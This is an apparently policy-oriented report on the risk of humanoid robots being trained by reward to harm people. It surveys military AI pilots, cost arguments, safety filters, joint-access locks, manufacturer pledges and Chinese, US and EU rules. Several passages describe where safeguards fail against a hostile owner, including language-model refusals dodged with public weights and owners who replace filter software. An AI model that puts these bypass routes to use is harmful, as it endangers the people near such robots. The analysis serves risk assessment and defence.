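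Centaur was tested in combat beyond visual range, in which pilots detect each other with sensors at long distance. By the third flight, it was flying against a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur controlled the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

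Unlike the boxing robots trained by self-play, these agents faced opponents controlled by humans. But a pilot's choices affect the opponent only through the movements of an aircraft, and the simulator can represent the physics of those movements well. The aircraft also never touched each other, so the developers did not have to simulate contact. A humanoid dealing with a person at close range would face both contact and a much wider variety of human behaviour. The aircraft programmes are therefore strong evidence about what states can organise, but weaker evidence about humanoids.

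Neither programme involved a humanoid, so they don't establish that any armed force trains humanoids to fight this way. An army that buys a commercial humanoid will very probably get a walking policy trained by reward. The same robot might carry supplies, inspect a building or hold a weapon while a soldier steers it. Showing that it had been trained to harm people would require evidence about the reward used to train its combat behaviour, not just its appearance or the fact that an army uses it. States also have other weapons, and would need a particular reason to prefer a humanoid.

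### Malfunctions and trained harm

News stories about robots that "attack" people usually don't involve robots trained to do harm. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an event in Tianjin, China, in February 2025, when a Unitree H1 behaved aggressively towards a visitor who had held out a hand to it. The entry attributes this to a programming or sensor error and records no injury. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the exact cause, but nothing in it suggests that anyone had trained the robot to attack.

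Better testing, more distance from the public and an emergency stop reduce the risk from a malfunction, but they depend on an operator who wants the robot to be safe. Someone who has trained a robot to do harm would not use them.

None of the research or news reports cited here documents an attack on a person by a robot that someone had trained with a harm-directed reward. This finding is limited because it isn't based on a systematic search of incident databases, court records or police reports. Such a case might also be hard to recognise. Investigators who recovered the robot could see what it did but might need the training code to establish why, because the policy file doesn't record the reward. Reporters would have even less information and could easily describe a trained attack as a malfunction, or the reverse.

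### Whether the route adds much risk

The argument for treating this route as unimportant is that the alternatives are much easier. A person acting alone would have to buy an expensive machine, learn two technical fields and solve a problem that well-funded teams still often hand to an operator, and the robot might still fall over. Anyone able to do all this could cause harm in simpler ways, and knowing that the method exists doesn't help the rest. The contests support this argument when it comes to tactics. A lone attacker with one humanoid also seems to have little reason to train a policy to make decisions, since steering the robot takes so much less work.

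The opposing argument is that a trained policy, unlike an operator, can act while its owner is elsewhere and can be copied by anyone. A group that steers 20 robots needs 20 willing people, any of whom may back out, make a mistake or inform the police. With an autonomous policy, the group needs no more people for 20 robots than for one.

A simple calculation shows when copying pays. Suppose it costs $F$ to train a policy and $w$ to pay an operator for each robot. For $n$ robots, training is cheaper when

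$$n>\frac{F}{w}$$

A company that stages robot soccer shows might spend $200,000 on training, or $5,000 per robot on operators for the season. Training would save money only with more than 40 robots, which would cost over $2 million at the T800's price. These training and operator costs are invented, but the pattern is general. With one or two robots, copying the training saves too little to matter, and an organisation that can afford dozens usually has other means available.

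If a developer releases a trained policy, $F$ falls to the cost of downloading it and making it run on a similar robot, because the developer has already paid for the training. The Shenzhen qualifiers depend on policies being portable, since judges load each team's policy files into the official simulator and check that they reproduce the submitted performance. Getting a policy to work in a judge's simulator is easier than getting it to work on another physical robot, whose joints may be more worn. Still, standard models like the G1 and the T800 make it more likely that one team's policy will run on another owner's machine.

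Autonomy is harder to judge. The Shanghai reports describe robots that located and responded to an opponent without help, but that opponent was another T800 inside a small cage. A robot that had to find a particular person in an ordinary street or building would need much better perception and would have no repair crew. The argument from autonomy depends on robots being able to do this, which nobody has publicly demonstrated, although the separate abilities involved are improving fast.

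For an individual today, the argument that simpler means would be chosen is the stronger one. It is less convincing for a capable group that wants to act from a distance or without many accomplices, and it may weaken for everyone as robots become cheaper. The greatest change would come if someone released a policy that let a common robot reliably find and pursue people, because later users would then need only the robot and enough access to run the file.

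## Where the route could be blocked

Someone who wants to train a robot to hurt people depends on tools and products that others control. A language-model provider can refuse to help, a developer can keep a trained policy private, a manufacturer can decline a sale or lock access to the joints, and a government can pass a law. Most of these measures work better against accidents or outsiders who break into a robot than against an owner who trains a policy at home.

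### Language models, simulators and released policies

A language-model provider can train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter the model's output and close customers' accounts. Over a long project, it may also notice a worrying pattern that no single request would reveal. These measures could hinder a novice who needs help with a new skill, although models refused far fewer harmful requests when controlling a robot than in text. They have no effect on someone who runs a model with public weights or already has the expertise.

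Simulators offer even less opportunity for control. Anyone can download Isaac Lab and run it on a private computer, where nobody reviews the reward function. An automatic check would have to detect a harmful purpose in arithmetic on positions and speeds, much of which is the same for harmless skills.

Developers have more influence over trained policies because they can decide what to publish, though they can't recall copies once a file is public. Withholding another walking policy would achieve little, because such policies are already public. But if a policy could reliably find and pursue people, its developers could describe the results and let reviewers test it without releasing the file. This would make the work harder for others to verify, and it would delay access only until another team published something equivalent. Nobody appears to have measured how long that would take for robot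 skills.

### Why limits on computing power have little grip

Regulators sometimes use computing power to identify the AI systems that need most attention, since the largest models require thousands of expensive chips. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A simple formula shows how far robot training falls below this:

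$$C=R\,t$$

Here $C$ is the largest number of operations a card can perform in $t$ seconds, and $R$ is its speed in operations per second. For a fast consumer card, $R$ is roughly $10^{14}$. In the 15 minutes it took to train a walking policy, such a card could perform at most $9\times10^{16}$ operations, about 100 million times fewer than the threshold. In ten days of continuous training, the total would still be more than 100,000 times smaller than the threshold.

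A compute threshold low enough to cover this training would also cover video games, film effects and student projects. Cloud companies could check their customers, but a person with a suitable graphics card doesn't need the cloud. Restricting sales of new cards would leave millions of existing ones in use.

More computing power would still help an attacker by allowing more attempts. At 15 minutes per policy, the 80 policies in a Eureka search would take 20 hours on one card. Slower hardware would make that search inconvenient but wouldn't prevent it.

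### Buying a robot

A robot is harder to obtain than a simulator, and its manufacturer and dealers can ask buyers what they plan to do with it and refuse suspicious orders. These checks may stop a careless buyer but not one who lies plausibly, and they don't cover a robot that a customer later sells or lends.

Checking buyers will get harder as robots become more common. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that companies shipped around 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and that an official expected over 100,000 for the full year.

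The same article describes a proposal from China's industry ministry to give every humanoid a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Like the chassis number on a car, the identifier could help police trace a robot to its registered buyer. It might deter someone who expects an investigation, but it wouldn't stop the robot from running a harmful policy.

### Access to the joints

A trained policy has no physical effect unless a robot's motors follow its output. Most of the walking and soccer policies control every joint directly, so they need low-level control access. A manufacturer can block new joint-level policies by selling a robot that accepts only commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left".

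Closing off direct control of the joints is probably the strongest way to block this route, because it works after training, no matter who trained the policy or how. But it prevents only new motor skills. A person could still steer the robot or write a program that chooses among its built-in movements. If those movements already include punches and kicks, as they do on the T800, the restriction removes much less of the danger.

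Manufacturers already restrict some access to their robots, usually including the motor firmware. Robotics researchers writing for ScienceAlert say the Unitree H1 comes with a software kit that lets owners develop their own AI, but only to a limited extent.

There is little public evidence on how well restrictions hold against a robot's owner. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, assessed the security of three humanoids: Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit. They compared 39 known types of attack with 35 defences, weighted the results by risk, and gave the robots scores between 39.9 and 79.5 percent. The wide range suggests that some robots are much better protected than others, but the scores don't show how well any of them would withstand an owner with unlimited time and physical possession.

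### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is a program that sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on each command that would keep the robot within a set of safe states and replaces any other command with the closest one that would. A policy that only moves joints can't refuse a request, so the filter checks its actions separately.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$. It is positive when the robot's state $x$ is inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter allows a command $u$ only if

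$$\dot h(x,u)\geq-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is how fast the safety margin $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but it has to slow down as the margin shrinks. Among all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one that differs least from the policy's command:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2$$

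Suppose a robot walks towards a wall and should stay at least half a metre away. The margin is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 metres. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, the highest permitted speed in metres per second equals the margin in metres.

| Distance to wall | Margin | Speed the policy requests | Speed the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
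| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the condition always holds, the margin after $t$ seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by $e^{-\alpha t}$. This lower bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so the robot never crosses the line.

The filter's guarantee depends on the robot moving as predicted. A wheeled robot can slow down almost at once, but a humanoid may need another step to avoid falling. The filter also needs an accurate position for the wall, and an error in the camera's distance estimate can make an unsafe command look safe.

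*SHIELD* (2025) tested a filter on a Unitree G1 that walked with a learned policy. The team recorded how the physical robot responded to commands and trained a model of how those responses differed from a simpler prediction, including the random variation in the differences. The filter used this model to keep the chance of breaking the safety condition low, though not zero. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors using its own sensors, and the walking policy didn't need retraining.

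*CBF-RL* (2025) applied the filter during training instead. The filter corrected unsafe actions in simulation, and an additional reward encouraged the policy to choose safe actions itself. A physical G1 then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. This removes the need for a separate program on the robot, but it only works if the person training the policy wants it to be safe.

Both experiments are good evidence that filters can prevent some collisions. They tested obstacle avoidance, so they provide little evidence about a robot whose owner wants contact. A person who trains the policy and controls all the software also decides whether to include a filter and what counts as safe.

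Protecting people would also require a more complicated safe set than one defined by distance from a wall. A filter that forbids all contact would stop a care robot from helping someone out of bed, so the filter would have to permit some contact and distinguish support from assault, often with cameras that have only a partial view.

### Limits in software and hardware

A limit constrains an owner more if the owner can't easily replace the part that enforces it. The ratings below are judgements based on who normally controls each part. No published test seems to compare these limits against a hostile owner.

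| Location of the limit | Information it can use | Who normally controls it | Hold on a hostile owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable software | Cameras, maps and body readings | Whoever installs the software | Weak |
| Motor firmware | Angle, speed and torque of a joint | Usually the manufacturer | Moderate if access stays closed |
| Separate safety hardware | Readings from its own sensors | The manufacturer or a specialist | Moderate to strong |
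| Motors and body | None | The manufacturer, through the physical design | Strong, but it also limits useful work |

Software with camera access is the most likely to detect a nearby person, but it is often the easiest part for an owner to replace. Motor firmware is harder to change, but it can't distinguish an arm reaching for a box from one reaching for a person. A limit on joint speed applies in both cases, so it also slows the robot's ordinary work.

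A manufacturer could put a camera, person detector and motor cut-off in a sealed safety unit. The unit would have better information and be harder to alter, but it would add cost and could itself fail. It would also have to allow the physical contact that care work requires.

Switching off the motors is not always safe either. A bipedal robot needs active control to stay upright, so a failure can make it fall and trap someone underneath. Current humanoids weigh 66 kg on average, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), and almost all have hard outer surfaces. Safety hardware may need to bring the robot into a stable position before cutting power, which is harder than stopping an industrial arm.

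Surve and colleagues mention secure boot and tamper-evident hardware as defences. Secure boot checks that a computer starts only with approved software. Tamper-evident hardware reveals interference, which is useful to an investigator or a rental company. But revealing a change is much weaker protection than preventing it when the person making the change owns the robot and doesn't mind leaving evidence.

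### What closed robots would cost research

Researchers need access to a robot's joints to run new walking and soccer policies, measure its motors and test whether a policy is safe. If manufacturers blocked that access on every robot, much of this work would move inside their companies, and outsiders would find it harder to check the manufacturers' claims.

As a compromise, manufacturers could sell robots that accept only high-level commands by default and give approved laboratories direct control of the joints. They could tie each permission to one robot and log who received it. This would make casual misuse harder and leave a record to check if something went wrong.

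Approval would still take time and money. A large university could handle the paperwork, but a small school, an independent researcher or a team in a country with few dealers might lose access. A student at an approved laboratory could still misuse a robot, and robots already sold with open access would remain open. If only one company introduced restrictions, buyers could choose a competitor.

The case for restricting access is strongest for heavy, powerful humanoids. The 3.5 kg OP3 is useful for research and much less able to injure someone than a 75 kg T800. Restricting only the larger robots would preserve much of the research at a lower risk, although some problems, such as balancing a full-size body, can only be studied on a large machine.

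### The manufacturers' pledge

In October 2022, six robotics organisations promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprints their letter, which followed videos of people fitting guns to commercial robots.

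The companies promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They also called on governments to prohibit misuse. The letter set no schedule for these features and no penalty for breaking the promise, and it exempted existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge addresses deliberate misuse more directly than most safety standards do, but it is mainly about attaching weapons to robots. It mentions people who might use robots to harm or intimidate others, but its specific commitments don't clearly cover an owner who trains an unmodified humanoid to strike someone.

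Most of the evidence on what happened afterwards concerns Unitree. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) reports that Unitree held over 60 percent of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023 and that its consumer models are sold on Amazon. Reviewing every buyer's plans is difficult at that scale, especially when another company handles the sale.

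The research firm Kharon, in an account of the Chinese army's use of Unitree robots, reports that Chinese state television published a video featuring the company's technology in May 2024. Military use doesn't prove that Unitree supplied the army directly or approved that use. Kharon also quotes Austin Wang, who argues that new Chinese rules on military information would prevent Unitree from disclosing what it knew.

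In June 2026, the US Department of Defense (2026) included Unitree in an updated list of what it calls Chinese military companies. Martina reports that the Pentagon described the company as a contributor to China's defence industry. Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use. The listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology. It doesn't establish that Unitree broke the pledge, or give the company any new control over its customers.

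The evidence doesn't show that the pledge has prevented weaponisation, and the pledge's wording would make a violation hard to prove. EngineAI, which makes the T800, was not among the six original signatories.

### Which rules address misuse

Most of the relevant rules concern accidents, foreign control or exports. The table shows each rule's status in December 2026 and whether it covers deliberate harm by an owner.

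| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 | Accidents | Deliberate harm by an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | Yes, at industrial sites | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | No specific control on private owners |
| EU AI Act | In force, but duties for high-risk AI don't yet apply | Partly | Very little |
| US restrictions on foreign robots | In force since July 2026 | No | No |
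| Chinese export controls | Take effect on 29 December 2026 | No | Only indirectly, by restricting some exports |
| Chinese ethics standard for humanoids | Proposed | Partly | Identifiers could help investigations |

Existing safety standards fit humanoids badly. Prather and Keller explain that most assume a robot is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. In their report for an IEEE study group, they call for common ways to classify humanoids, measure their stability and assess how they interact with people. They recognise malicious control as a risk, but their recommendations mainly aim to make robots predictable enough to use.

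The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would address the balancing problem. It covers industrial workplaces where the public has restricted access, and excludes household use and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It considers intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a worker handling the robot incorrectly.

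The draft had reached committee consultation by June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. On that schedule, the standard would be ready around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European adoption project that began in January 2026.

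ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers robots outside factories and includes requirements for physical contact with people. It was in the approval phase in June 2026 and will replace the 2014 version of ISO 13482. Like the industrial draft, it can guide a responsible manufacturer but can't force an owner to train a safe policy.

Research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions.

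Beyond the usual protection against accidents, the EU Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and machines to keep evidence of changes to their software. A business that makes a substantial modification can take on the manufacturer's legal duties, but a non-professional who modifies their own machine for their own use does not. Someone who retrains their own robot at home may therefore fall outside the rules meant to make a modified product safe.

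The AI Act places its main duties on companies and organisations that provide or use high-risk AI, including AI with a safety function in some regulated products. It excludes military systems and exempts people from the duties of AI users when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The Act could make a commercial robot safer, but it does not specifically ban privately training a policy to injure someone.

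### American and Chinese restrictions

On 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-produced advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. Its notice cites dependence on foreign suppliers, surveillance and the risk of a hostile actor taking control remotely (FCC, 2026). New models can't receive the equipment authorisation they need unless the government grants an exemption.

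Chan reports that under the restriction, owners can keep using their existing robots and Chinese companies can keep selling models the United States had already approved. The ban doesn't cover American-made robots. By late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), exemptions covered products such as a floor cleaner and automated warehouse vehicles. Applicants have to disclose their ownership and supply chains and plan to move production to the United States, but the process Steptoe describes doesn't assess what customers might train their robots to do.

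The Pentagon's listing of Unitree as a Chinese military company restricts defence contracts but isn't an immediate sanction, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. It doesn't prohibit a private person from owning or programming a Unitree robot.

China's export controls apply more directly to training. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) reports that exporters will need licences for some heavy, fast or otherwise capable legged robots. The controls also cover simulation and training software designed specifically for legged robots, and technology for controlling their movement. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

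Most finished humanoids appear to be exempt from China's export controls, because the announcement excludes two-legged robots that can't be assembled into a controlled type. Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* reports that the Chinese government says it excluded them because they have limited military potential. But Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* notes earlier reporting that China's defence industry was accelerating research into military uses for humanoids.

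The software controls could make some Chinese tools harder to obtain abroad. They won't stop someone who already has the software or uses a general physics simulator from another country. Because they apply to exporters, they don't regulate what an owner inside China trains.

China is also working on domestic standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan for at least 100 by 2028, including ones on safety governance and ethics. A separate proposal in December for a mandatory ethics standard focuses on privacy, emotional dependence and consent to intimate contact. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft it. It would also assign responsibilities to developers and operators, but it would not create a technical barrier to an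 owner who ignores them.

Laws against assault and other violence apply regardless of the tool, so they address deliberate misuse more directly than robot safety rules do. Their weakness is that police may have no reason to investigate someone who trains a policy on a private computer until that person makes a threat or uses the robot. If investigators then recover the reward code, it could be important evidence of intent.
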